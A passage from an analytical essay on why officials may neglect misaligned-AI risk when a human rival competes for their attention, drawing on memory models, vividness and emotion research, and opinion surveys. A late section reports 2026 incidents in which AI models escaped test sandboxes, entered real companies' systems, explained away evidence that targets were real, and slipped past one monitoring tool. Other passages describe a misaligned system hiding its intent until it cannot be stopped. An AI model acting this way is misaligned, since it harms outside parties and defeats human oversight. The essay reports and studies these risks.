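| Death of a loved one | 1.95 | +0.10 | +0.03 |

The more similar the experience was to a cyberattack, the more it raised people's estimates. The overall effect of the bereavement prompt was too small to distinguish from chance, but the effect was 0.22 among people who thought bereavement relatively similar to a cyberattack and almost zero among the rest. The prompts concerned participants' own lives, so they gave no new information, yet the identity theft prompt clearly changed the answers. People therefore must not have been making full use of their memories of identity theft before the prompt.

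The evidence for interference is weaker. If interference occurs, prompting people to recall one very similar experience should reduce the influence of their other experiences. Across all participants, the effect was in that direction but could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.21). It was statistically significant only among people who gave high answers to a question about snowy cities, which played the same role as the one about red hair. In the Covid surveys, living in a badly hit state was associated with somewhat higher estimates only among people who had never had a serious illness or injury. That pattern also fits interference, but the difference in this group was small and inconclusive (p = 0.09).

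### Memories of war and the risk from AI

Under this model, a visible rival could distort judgments about AI. Memories of wars and hostile states closely resemble a new attack by the rival, so they make such an attack easy to picture. If they also slightly resemble an AI takeover, they will come to mind when officials think about the risk of a takeover and block the few more useful memories, such as those of software that failed unexpectedly.

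Some invented numbers show how this might work. Suppose an official remembers two serious software failures and some number of wars or clashes with hostile states. The values for each memory are:

| Memory | Similarity to defeat by the rival | Chance it helps picture defeat | Similarity to AI takeover | Chance it helps picture takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A war | 0.8 | 50% | 0.2 | 1% |
| A software failure | 0.1 | 0% | 0.5 | 10% |

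With ten memories of war, the total similarity to a takeover is 10 × 0.2 = 2 for the wars and 2 × 0.5 = 1 for the software failures. When the official thinks about a takeover, a war therefore comes to mind two-thirds of the time and a software failure one-third of the time. The estimate is 2/3 × 1% + 1/3 × 10% = 4%. No reliable statistic exists for the official to remember instead, so θ is 1. The same calculation gives the other figures:

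| Memories of war | Estimated chance of defeat | Estimated chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% |
| 10 | 49% | 4% |
| 20 | 49% | 2.8% |

Going from ten memories of war to twenty barely affects the estimate for the rival, but it lowers the estimate for a takeover by almost a third. In the opening example, anyone who put the chance of takeover below 3% wrongly preferred to accept the AI. An official with twenty memories of war would make that mistake without having learned anything about AI.

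This is an inference from the model, since Bordalo and colleagues did not ask anyone about a catastrophe caused by AI. Their closest result is that older people, and people who had been through hardships such as military service, gave lower estimates for Covid. A long career spent watching a human enemy might similarly lower estimates of AI risk, but that depends on interference, the part of the model with the weakest support.

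Memories of war could also have the opposite effect if officials see a takeover as a kind of invasion or coup, because those memories would then help them picture it. If each memory of war had a similarity of 0.6 to a takeover and a 20% chance of helping an official picture one, ten of them would raise the estimate from 10% to about 19%. Researchers could find out which effect is closer to the truth by asking officials to rate the similarity, as participants in the cyberattack experiment did.

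The model also predicts that people overestimate rare events in general, because many of their other memories can help them picture one. This fits the estimates for botulism and Covid, and it suggests that people might also overestimate a small chance of takeover. But the prediction assumes that an event appears in people's relevant experience as often as its true probability implies. No AI system has ever taken over, so nobody has experienced a takeover, whether the chance of a future one is 5% or one in a million. The model therefore doesn't show whether people overestimate or underestimate that chance.

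### When experience cannot teach

Yudkowsky's worry about extinction starts from how people learn from smaller disasters. Dams and levees prevent minor floods, and people who no longer see floods take fewer precautions. When a flood gets through, it causes so much more damage that the average yearly damage rises. Something similar could happen with AI if years of small, correctable failures persuaded people that failures are always small and correctable.

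The difficulty is worse for extinction, because people can look back only on disasters that somebody survived. The closest precedent may be the eruption of the Toba volcano around 73,000 BCE, which may have left only a few thousand humans alive. It happened long before writing, so nobody remembers it the way people remember a war.

Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, builds on this point to make a broader argument about rare catastrophes. The title plays on the "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin a shared resource, such as a pasture, because each of them gains by taking more. Societies can learn from experience to prevent that, but they can't learn in the same way from a catastrophe that has never happened. Wiener argues that an "unavailability heuristic" leads people to neglect such a catastrophe. He expects experts to be more worried than the public about rare catastrophes,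 whereas the public is often more worried about dangers that people have experienced.

Wiener concludes that the inability to learn from experience is a better reason for acting in advance than uncertainty is, but warns that a precaution against one catastrophe can increase the risk of another and so needs careful analysis. This warning applies to the state in the opening example whether it uses the AI or refuses it.

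Wiener's claim that people neglect rare catastrophes seems to conflict with experiments in which they overestimate rare dangers, possibly because the experiments name the danger and ask for a number. People who would never have thought of smallpox had to give an estimate for it, and their estimates were too high. Officials could likewise put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% in a survey and still not mention it in a meeting about the rival. Their estimate would be twice the 5% in the opening example, but their attention weight would be close to zero.

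## Why does a human enemy hold attention better than a danger without a face?

In a 1982 review of the laboratory evidence, the psychologists Taylor and Thompson concluded that the effect of vividness was "weak if existent at all", although most people expect vivid information to persuade better than dull information, and many advertisers and health campaigners design their messages accordingly. A vivid message presented alone did little to change people's judgments. The effects were clearer when several things competed for attention and one of them stood out. A rival and an AI risk compete in this way when officials have to weigh them in the same decision, and a human enemy has several features that help it stand out.

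### Vivid messages, alone and in competition

Blondé and Girandola, who quote that verdict, later combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants, most of them students. In each experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to a vivid or plain version of a message, then measured their attitudes, their intentions to act, or both. The vivid version might have a photograph in place of a scientific diagram, or a personal story in place of statistics. The table shows the average advantage of the vivid version in standard deviations.

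| Experiments included | Effect on attitudes | Effect on intentions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Without outliers | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Without small samples | 0.22 | 0.32 |

An effect of 0.31 means that the average person who saw the vivid version had a more favorable attitude than about 62% of those who saw the plain one. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. Removing the outliers lowers the 62% figure to about 57%.

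Even these figures may be too high. Blondé and Girandola left out experiments that reported a non-significant result without the underlying averages, which removes weak effects from the sample. Their plots of the results were also lopsided, as happens when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. A formal test for this bias fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07 for attitudes and 0.09 for intentions), and their conclusion that the bias was unlikely seems too confident.

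The effect also varied a great deal between experiments. It was larger where people remembered more of the message, though only a few experiments measured memory. In one study that Blondé and Girandola describe, vivid information influenced judgments only after a delay. For attitudes, vividness helped more with positive topics, such as a product for sale, than with negative ones, such as testing for HIV. This counts against the assumption that vividness works best for threats.

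Vivid details can even make a message less persuasive. In one experiment, people who heard a concrete version of a recorded editorial agreed with it less than people who heard an abstract version, possibly because the details distracted them from the argument. In two other experiments, people rated a vivid message as more persuasive, but it did not change their own attitudes any more than a plain one did. This may explain why people still believe that vividness persuades despite such results.

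These experiments compared people who received a vivid message with people who received a plain one. Someone with only one message to read can give it full attention, even if it is dull. Officials rarely have only one. Suppose a security council has one hour. If the only item is a technical report on the suspect AI system, the report gets the whole hour. If the council also has to look at photographs of enemy tanks near the border, it has less time for the report, even if the photographs don't change anyone's opinion of the tanks.

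In the worked example, the decision depended on the ratio between the attention weights of the two dangers. Competition for attention changes that ratio directly, so it could affect the decision even if vividness alone persuades hardly anyone. The AI risk might get more attention when the competing topic is duller. For example, the same technical report could dominate a meeting about office leases.

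### Terrorism and climate change

The psychologist Dan Gilbert (2006), in *It's The End Of The World As We Know It*, argued that Americans worried much more about terrorism than about global warming because the human brain evolved to respond to threats that involve human intentions, offend moral feelings, are close in time and arrive suddenly. Terrorism has all four features, while global warming, which Gilbert says "lacks a mustache", has none.

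The difference shows up in government spending. Sunstein (2007), in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, pointed out that the Iraq war had already cost the United States more than it could have expected to pay under the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions. Sunstein argues that people roughly weigh the costs and benefits of such measures, and that availability, probability neglect, outrage and shortsightedness all influence their judgment. After the September 11 attacks, these influences made people willing to support major steps against terrorism and left them fairly indifferent to climate change. Sunstein expected Americans to support major steps on climate only if the costs seemed acceptably low, or if new information, perhaps from a dramatic incident, convinced them that they would benefit fairly soon.

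The comparison is suggestive, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from having a human enemy, because the two dangers differ in many other ways. One, which has little to do with psychology, is who benefits from prevention. A country that cuts its emissions pays for the cuts itself and shares the benefit with the whole world, whereas a country that prevents an attack at home keeps much of the benefit. Similarly, if the state in the opening example refuses the AI, it alone bears the extra risk of defeat, but everyone gains from the lower risk of an AI takeover. It might therefore give the takeover less weight out of self-interest, even if it pictured both dangers equally well.

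### Intention

Influenza kills between 250,000 and 500,000 people in a typical year and anthrax kills almost nobody, yet Gilbert says people worry more about anthrax because someone would have to release it on purpose, as a weapon. People have always needed to know what others want and plan, so they constantly think about intentions. Gilbert suggests that few people would remember the date if lightning had brought two airplanes down on a New York skyscraper.

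Gilbert's essay gives these as examples and reports no experiment. Intention may not be the only reason people worry more about anthrax than influenza, since anthrax is also less familiar and nobody knows how many people a large attack would kill.

Experiments on punishment can hold the harm constant and vary only the intention. In a study from *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, a paper on punishment and forgiveness in organizations, participants could take money away from a wrongdoer. When they had their moral identity (their sense of themselves as moral people) in mind, they took an average of €12.91 for an intentional wrong and €7.76 for an unintentional one. Otherwise, they took about €8 in both cases. A leader who describes a conflict as a struggle between good and evil might therefore make the rival's intentions matter more, although the study did not test this.

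*The Importance of Unfair Intentions and Outcome Inequality for Punishment* describes an experiment that varied an offender's intention separately from the outcome. The researchers expected bystanders to punish unfair intentions, and victims to punish both unfair intentions and unequal outcomes. Victims punished more harshly than bystanders, but the researchers found no difference in kind in how the two groups punished.

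Punishment is only an indirect measure of attention. A person might notice an accident just as quickly as a deliberate attack but think it deserves no penalty. The experiments show that intention can affect how people respond to a wrong they already know about. Gilbert's claim that intention also determines what people notice needs other evidence.

A human enemy can also try to be noticed, unlike influenza or rising seas. Sunstein (2003), in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, remarks that terrorists show a working knowledge of probability neglect and can produce public fear far greater than the expected loss would justify. A hostile state can do much the same with a missile parade or a televised threat.

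### Moral outrage

People who feel insulted or disgusted usually do something about it. Gilbert points out that every society has moral rules about food and sex but none has one about atmospheric chemistry, so a warmer climate doesn't make people feel angry or disgraced. People also react more strongly to nuclear waste than to natural radon, which fits this account.

Anger also affects what people will pay for. In experiments on altruistic punishment, people spend their own money to punish someone who behaved unfairly, with no obvious benefit to themselves. *Altruistic punishment is connected to trait anger, not trait altruism* cites earlier research in which anger predicted this spending better than people's judgments of how unfair the behavior was. Two officials could therefore agree that a rival broke a treaty and on how serious the breach was, while only the angrier one wanted to spend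 money to punish the rival.

### A wrongdoer people can identify

An enemy is usually a particular person. Small and Loewenstein (2005), in *The Devil You Know*, tested whether this matters by comparing identified wrongdoers with equivalent unidentified ones. *The Influence of Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*, by Blanke and Twardawski, describes in detail the game they used. Each player could share money with the group, which benefited everyone, or keep it and profit at the expense of those who shared. Players who shared could then spend money to punish those who had not. Some knew which player they were punishing and others did not.

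People punished identified wrongdoers more, even though the identification revealed nothing meaningful about them. Their self-reported anger partly explained the difference. Small and Loewenstein proposed that people generally have stronger feelings of every kind toward an identified person, which would also explain why they give more to an identified victim than to a statistical one.

Later results have been much less consistent. Blanke and Twardawski review several studies in which identification helped the offender. Baron and Ritov expected to repeat the original finding, but people in their study wanted to punish identified offenders less. Another team found that people punished identified offenders more leniently for minor offenses, such as littering in a park. In a study of alleged sexual harassment, people judged an identified offender more favorably and were less supportive of disciplinary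 action or criminal charges.

The general rule has also lost support in studies of victims. In 2024, Maier and colleagues reanalyzed the studies in an earlier meta-analysis of the identified victim effect. They found moderate evidence of publication bias and strong evidence against an average effect. Several other teams have failed to replicate the effect.

Blanke and Twardawski suggest that the results for offenders depend on who does the punishing. Victims feel angry, and more so when they have a particular person to be angry at. Bystanders have less reason for anger, and knowing more about an offender may help them understand why the person did it. In an experiment by Kogut, people wanted to punish an identified offender more than an unidentified one if they took the victim's perspective, and less if they took the offender's. In a second experiment, which assigned no perspective, people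 were again more lenient when the offender was identified.

None of those studies directly compared victims with bystanders, so Blanke and Twardawski designed one that would. Peer Community in Registered Reports, a body that reviews research plans, approved the design before any data existed. If their explanation is right, a government that has suffered attacks should react more strongly to an enemy with a known leader than to an anonymous one. Allies that were not attacked might become more sympathetic as they learned about the same leader.

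These experiments compare one human wrongdoer with another, and both have intentions, so they cannot show how people respond to a named enemy compared with a machine.

### Closeness in time and sudden change

People duck within milliseconds when a baseball flies toward their eyes. They evolved the ability to plan for distant dangers much more recently, and Gilbert thinks they are still bad at it. They see global warming as a future threat rather than an immediate one.

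Slow change is also easy to miss. If the hum of a refrigerator rose in pitch over several weeks, nobody in the house might notice. Gilbert says that residents of Los Angeles put up with a dramatic increase in traffic because it took decades, but would have shut down the city if it had happened in a day. These examples illustrate the point but don't test it.

An enemy army at the border is close in both space and time, because it is already there and could attack overnight. The AI danger is harder to place. In the opening example, the system is ready for use, so the risk begins as soon as the state switches it on. But the harm might come only years later, after the state has gradually given the system more access and independence. Each extension could look too small to deserve its own meeting. If so, officials may overlook the danger more because it grows gradually than because it is far off.

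### Fear and anger

Americans' reactions to September 11 show that something can draw attention to an enemy without making the enemy look more dangerous.

Lerner, Gonzalez, Small and Fischhoff (2003), in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, studied a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. They expected fear and anger to have opposite effects, although both are unpleasant. Frightened people tend to feel uncertain and powerless, while angry people tend to feel sure of what happened and able to do something about it. In an account quoted by the security writer Schneier (2008) in *Security Perception*, Lerner says the researchers pilot-tested news clips of the attacks to find some that provoked fear and others that provoked anger, so they could use real coverage to influence people's emotions.

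Fear raised people's estimates of the risk and made them plan more precautions, while anger lowered both. The researchers found the same pattern in emotions that people already had, which makes it less likely that something else about the clips caused it. Men were less pessimistic about the risks than women, and differences in emotion accounted for 60% to 80% of that gap.

ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003) reports that people who were mainly angry generally thought further attacks less likely than frightened people did, but supported tougher policies. An enemy who makes people angry can therefore dominate their attention and still look beatable.

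Angry people gave lower estimates of the danger, but that does not mean they underestimated it. According to The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003), people in the surveys put their own chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack in the next year at 20%, and the average American's at 48%. If the lower figure had been right, terrorists would have directly affected more than 50 million Americans in a year. Because people overestimated the risk by so much, anger probably made their estimates more accurate by lowering them.

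Anger may cause a different error. Fischhoff, who led a further study by the same four researchers, warned that people who let themselves become angry may exaggerate the chance that anti-terror programs will succeed (quoted in Medical News Today, 2005). An angry government might likewise overestimate what an AI system could do to its rival.

The worked example shows how these effects might combine. Suppose fear doubles the original estimates in the first row of the table, while anger halves the estimated chance of defeat and makes the AI look certain to win. These adjustments are invented, and the losses from defeat and takeover are still 100 and 1,000.

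| State of mind | Chance of defeat without the AI | Chance of defeat with the AI | Chance of takeover | Apparent loss if it refuses | Apparent loss if it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 40% | 10% | 5% | 40 | 60 |
| Afraid of the rival only | 80% | 20% | 5% | 80 | 70 |
| Afraid of the rival and the AI | 80% | 20% | 10% | 80 | 120 |
| Angry at the rival | 20% | 0% | 5% | 20 | 50 |
| Angry at the rival and unworried by the AI | 20% | 0% | 1% | 20 | 10 |

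Fear of the rival makes the state accept the AI unless the fear spreads to the AI too. Anger at the rival makes the state refuse more firmly, because the rival seems beatable without the AI. An angry state accepts only if its confidence also spreads to the AI and lowers the estimated chance of takeover below 2%. This is possible, because Lerner's group had found in the laboratory that emotions carry over into later judgments, and they began the national study wondering whether the same would happen outside the laboratory. But they did not ask whether anger at a human enemy makes people less worried about a machine.

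An angry state might also want the AI for reasons unrelated to its own safety, such as punishing its rival. In the fourth row of the table, accepting the system looks worse by 30 units. If the people deciding valued a chance to punish the rival at more than 30 units, they would accept the system anyway, even after giving every danger its full weight. A critic would be wrong to say they had neglected the risk of takeover.

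Anger may also affect what people think about. In *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism*, Small, Lerner and Fischhoff prompted Americans to feel angry or sad about September 11, and the angry group named more causes for the attacks than the sad group. Officials who are angry at a rival may similarly spend a meeting on why the rival acts as it does, which would leave less time for the risk of misaligned AI.

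### An AI system with aims of its own

Gilbert complains that global warming, unlike a dictator, isn't trying to kill anyone. A misaligned AI system is more like the dictator in this respect, because it has aims, may be able to make plans, and may resist people who get in its way. The table compares such a system with a visible rival on each of the features above.

| Feature | Visible rival | Misaligned AI system |
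|---|---|---|
| Intention | Hostile aims, often openly declared | Aims that may be unknown and need not be hostile |
| Moral outrage | Past attacks and broken promises | No offense yet, or only minor ones |
| Identifiable wrongdoer | A named leader with a face | A product name and perhaps thousands of copies |
| Closeness in time | Already threatening | In use soon, but possibly harmless for years |
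| Sudden change | An attack | A sudden failure or a gradual loss of control |

A misaligned AI resembles a human enemy least in its motives. People understand human opponents partly because they know what it is like to want revenge, land or respect. A misaligned system might harm people only because they were in the way of another goal. The agent that ignored the moved coin showed no malice. Such a catastrophe would be not quite an attack or an accident, so we can't tell from the punishment experiments which one people would treat it as.

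A terrorist group needs people to notice it, but a misaligned system capable of planning would have reason to behave well until nobody could stop it. The most dangerous misaligned systems might therefore attract the least attention.

The public could eventually direct its outrage at the company that built the system or the officials who approved it. These people have names and faces, and could provoke as much anger as any foreign leader. But this anger would normally come after the harm, too late to influence the decision. Before then, the rival is an easier target. If the rival is also building AI, officials may find its system more alarming than their own because a hostile human stands behind it, even though their own could be just as badly misaligned.

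Researchers could test how much the missing features matter by telling two groups the same probability and death toll for an AI disaster, but describing the system as faulty equipment to one group and as a schemer to the other. If intention holds attention, the second group should spend more time on the danger and be willing to give up more to avoid it. It might also become angry and, going by the terrorism study, judge the danger easier to defeat.

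Officials can think of a misaligned AI as they would a staff member suspected of spying. This comparison fits better than a foreign enemy because their own engineers built the system and it works for them every day. Governments already take suspected spies seriously. They limit what a suspect can see, and few would put one in charge of planning a war just because the enemy was strong. Whether officials pay the same attention to a suspect AI may depend on whether they see it as a possible traitor or as a weapon that might malfunction.

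## Is AI misalignment really the harder danger to picture?

Decades ago, films gave AI a face, a hatred of humans and a date of attack, though a real misaligned system may have none of these. In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), a computer system called Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on August 29, 1997, and launches nuclear missiles at Russia. Anyone who has seen the film can picture an AI catastrophe at least as easily as an enemy invasion. If probability neglect depends on how easily people can picture a danger, it should make them worry too much about AI, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

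### A charismatic threat

Agar and Vilaça (2025) develop this objection in detail in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*. The sociologist Max Weber used "charisma" for the quality of leaders whom people treat as having superhuman powers. Agar and Vilaça extend the idea to dangers, which they compare to endangered animals. The public cares a great deal about the Siberian tiger and much less about the sandy blind mole-rat. In their view, Skynet is like the tiger and climate change is like the mole-rat.

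Agar and Vilaça separate worry that comes from new evidence about a danger from worry that comes from anything else. In the television series *The Last of Us*, a fungus brings humanity close to extinction. The series is no reason to worry about fungi, but a study showing that the fungus had started to infect mice would be. They accept that ChatGPT's abilities were a reason to worry a bit more about superintelligent AI, but they think films explain part of the increase in worry. They also adopt the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry". If so, extra worry about Skynet leaves less for climate change, or for the workers whom AI displaces.

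A scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made the point more cautiously. Books on superintelligence are full of vivid thought experiments that make the subject easy to discuss, but that doesn't mean it is "where the greatest risk lies". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, suggests that human-like descriptions may make speculative AI minds easier to picture, but notes that researchers still need to test this.

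These arguments are about where worry comes from and can't show that people worry too much. Showing that would require an estimate of how likely the danger is, and Agar and Vilaça say they don't offer one. If people already worried too little, a film could bring them closer to the right level by accident. Agar and Vilaça accept that this can happen with climate change.

### What a film image is worth

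Agar and Vilaça remark that few people who hear a warning about Skynet ask what Skynet is. So the image clearly comes to mind easily, but it is less clear that it makes a real AI catastrophe seem more likely.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that films help people imagine losing control of AI but also leave them thinking that this danger belongs with superhero villains. An official who knows the danger mainly from films might feel reassured by a system that drafts plans and finds software flaws, because it looks nothing like a killer robot. But a misaligned system could do such useful work for years before anyone had reason to object.

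The memory model of Bordalo and colleagues can show how much depends on whether people treat films as relevant. In the earlier example, an official with ten memories of war and two of software failures put the chance of an AI takeover at 4%. Suppose the official has also seen three films about rogue AI, each with a similarity of 0.8 to a takeover. The total similarity is then 2 for the wars, 1 for the software failures and 2.4 for the films, or 5.4 altogether. The result depends on the chance that a film helps the official picture a real takeover, which is again an invented number:

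| Chance that a film helps | Calculation | Estimated chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | (2 × 1% + 1 × 10% + 2.4 × 30%) / 5.4 | 16% |
| 4% | (2 × 1% + 1 × 10% + 2.4 × 4%) / 5.4 | 4% |
| 0% | (2 × 1% + 1 × 10%) / 5.4 | 2% |

An official who takes the films seriously quadruples their estimate. One who dismisses them as fiction halves theirs, because the films come to mind in place of the software failures. In the opening example, an estimate of 2% was low enough to make the state wrongly accept the AI.

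Films about other dangers have changed minds. Trippenbach and colleagues mention *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, which they think worked because viewers already knew the photographs of Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This explanation is after the fact, but it fits the idea that an image needs some resemblance to real experience. The first audiences for *Terminator 2* had no such experience of AI.

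Even people who think an AI catastrophe is likely may give it little attention. Jain, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered American voters from May 29 to June 3, 2026. Of these voters, 27% said that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or 25% of all voters surveyed, left AI out of their top two.

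The objection may therefore be right about many people's estimates. Anyone who calls extinction "likely" presumably puts its probability well above 5%, the median estimate in one survey of machine learning researchers. But these voters did not make AI a priority despite their high estimates, so their attention weight may still have been low. Some may have had a good reason not to prioritize AI, such as doubting that any politician would do much about the risk.

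Other surveys also suggest that there are limits to how strongly AI catastrophe captures people's attention. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. Most of the researchers work for groups that campaign on AI or advise campaigns. They measured how well messages mobilize people, not how likely people think each danger is. They also cite a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

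### Does one worry displace another?

Critics often argue that talk about extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

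One group in each experiment read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines as if for the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be, though not every experiment included every question. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. The p-values are adjusted for the number of comparisons.

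| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
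| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about extinction made AI seem more capable of causing it. In the first study, the reading also made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harm, which is the opposite of a distraction effect. The main evidence for distraction is the drop of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The larger third study did not replicate the drop.

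The experiments also count against the idea that the prospect of extinction is so gripping that it dominates people's thinking about AI. Participants in the third study thought AI was less likely to cause existential harm than immediate harm. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because existential harm could include human extinction. The scale may partly explain this, because someone who rates the impact of job losses 9 out of 10 can rate extinction only one point higher.

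People therefore don't have a fixed amount of concern to divide among dangers. This is awkward for Agar and Vilaça, and for anyone who assumes that dread of a rival automatically reduces concern about AI. But the result may not extend to rivals, because Hoes and Gilardi compared two kinds of harm from the same technology, and reading about one could easily remind people of the other. A report about enemy tanks has less connection with misaligned AI.

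Participants could also raise any rating without lowering another. Elke Weber's argument is about attention, which is harder to increase because the security council still has only one hour. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* draws a similar distinction, concluding that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to institutional agendas and funding.

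Agar and Vilaça themselves point out that people can divide up the dangers they worry about, so that someone looking for a cancer treatment can leave climate change to others. A government can do the same by giving each danger its own staff. Crowding out then matters most among the few leaders who have to consider every danger.

### Real examples from 2026

In 2026, people gained real incidents to recall, not just films. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models they were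 in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

Meta disclosed a similar incident in August (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026).

News coverage sometimes made these events resemble the films. *Fortune* titled its story about Anthropic's disclosure *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026). OpenAI's models had broken out, but Anthropic reported that Claude had used an open connection and had not deliberately tried to escape.

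People could also overestimate how common such incidents are. The same outside firm, Irregular, was involved in the tests behind the disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google, so the three examples are less independent than they seem. Anthropic's first search found unauthorized access in only six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. That rate is much harder to remember than a headline about a cage, though it is weak evidence of how a system would behave in a war.

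Anthropic first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. It changed its assessment in September, after studying them more closely and discovering a fourth. It found that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and were willing to risk harm to complete their tasks. The company calls this behavior misaligned, although it found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they were doing.

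For the state in the opening example, these incidents are a better guide to the danger of misaligned AI than Skynet is. That state also wants an AI that can break into computer networks, and such a system might attack a neutral country's hospital after reasoning its way to the false conclusion that the hospital was a permitted target. Officials could now picture this danger without having seen a film.

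The incidents also support the reply that misalignment can be hard to notice. The first two affected organizations that Anthropic reached had not detected anything, and Anthropic did not find one January incident until August. When it later tested its monitoring tools on the most serious case, one type failed to flag it because the model's reasoning led it to treat the target as simulated, though other tools would have caught it.

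None of these events was a full loss of control, since the companies could stop the models and correct the setup. That could lull people into expecting nothing worse, as levees make people complacent about floods.

### Opinion before and after the disclosures

Concern about AI has grown, but the available surveys cannot show how much the incidents changed people's view of the risk.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares polls from 2023 and about September 2026. The share of American liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If the incidents had simply made the danger easier to picture, conservatives should probably have become more concerned too. YouGov had also found concern rising among Americans during 2025, before any of the disclosures.

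Other comparisons are less useful. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared in September, about three months after Jain's survey found that 27% of voters thought extinction likely. The difference between the two figures doesn't show a dramatic change in opinion, because people can fear something without thinking it likely. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. If anger works as it did in the terrorism study, it could make people both more hostile to AI and more confident that they can control it.

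Even asking the same question just before and just after the disclosures would not isolate their effect, because people in the industry were also issuing warnings at the time. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year. Researchers could separate the effects by showing the incident reports to a randomly chosen half of a group and asking everyone to estimate the chance of losing control of an AI system.

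### Which parts of the danger people can picture

"AI misalignment" covers several things, some much easier to imagine than others. The last column of this table is a judgment based on the evidence above, not a survey result.

| Part of the danger | What people can draw on | Ease of picturing it |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile AI attacks humanity | Films | Easy, but real misalignment needs no hostility |
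| An AI harms outsiders while doing its task | The 2026 incidents | Fairly easy for anyone who followed the news |
| An AI misreads evidence in a way that suits its task | Anthropic's investigation | Harder, because the fault lies in the system's reasoning |
| People gradually lose the ability to correct a useful AI | Academic scenarios | Hard, because there may be no decisive moment |

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) examines two gradual scenarios, neither of which requires machines to rebel. In Kasirzadeh's, relatively small harms accumulate until society collapses. In the one by Kulveit and colleagues, people lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over more of the work.

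Jedlička doubts that people would let this happen quietly and expects strikes, sabotage and political conflict. In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed the power looms that threatened their jobs. Similar resistance to AI would give people vivid warnings long before they lost control completely.

That is less likely to help with a secret military system, because the public would not know what it was handing over. The few officials who did know would see that the system's plans usually worked. They might check its advice less often as their confidence grew, and find it harder each year to fight the rival without it. Even if they eventually could no longer switch it off, no single day would look like the one in the film.

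## Which danger do officials attend to when both are in front of them?

Researchers can rarely run experiments on officials, so the evidence about them comes mainly from archives, transcripts and crisis exercises. These sources are more realistic than laboratory experiments, but they make it harder to tell why an official paid attention to one danger and not another.

### How leaders judge an adversary

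A government can judge a rival's intentions by its actions, its weapons or the impression its leaders make in person. Many theories of international relations predict that governments will rely on actions and weapons, because these are expensive and therefore hard to fake. *In the Eye of the Beholder*, by the political scientist Yarhi-Milo, argues that leaders sometimes ignore such evidence in favor of information that is vivid or fits what they already believe. She argues that intelligence agencies rely on whatever they have most practice in measuring, which is usually weapons. She tested this "selective attention" theory on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports about how the Carter and Reagan administrations viewed the Soviet Union and how Britain viewed Nazi Germany.

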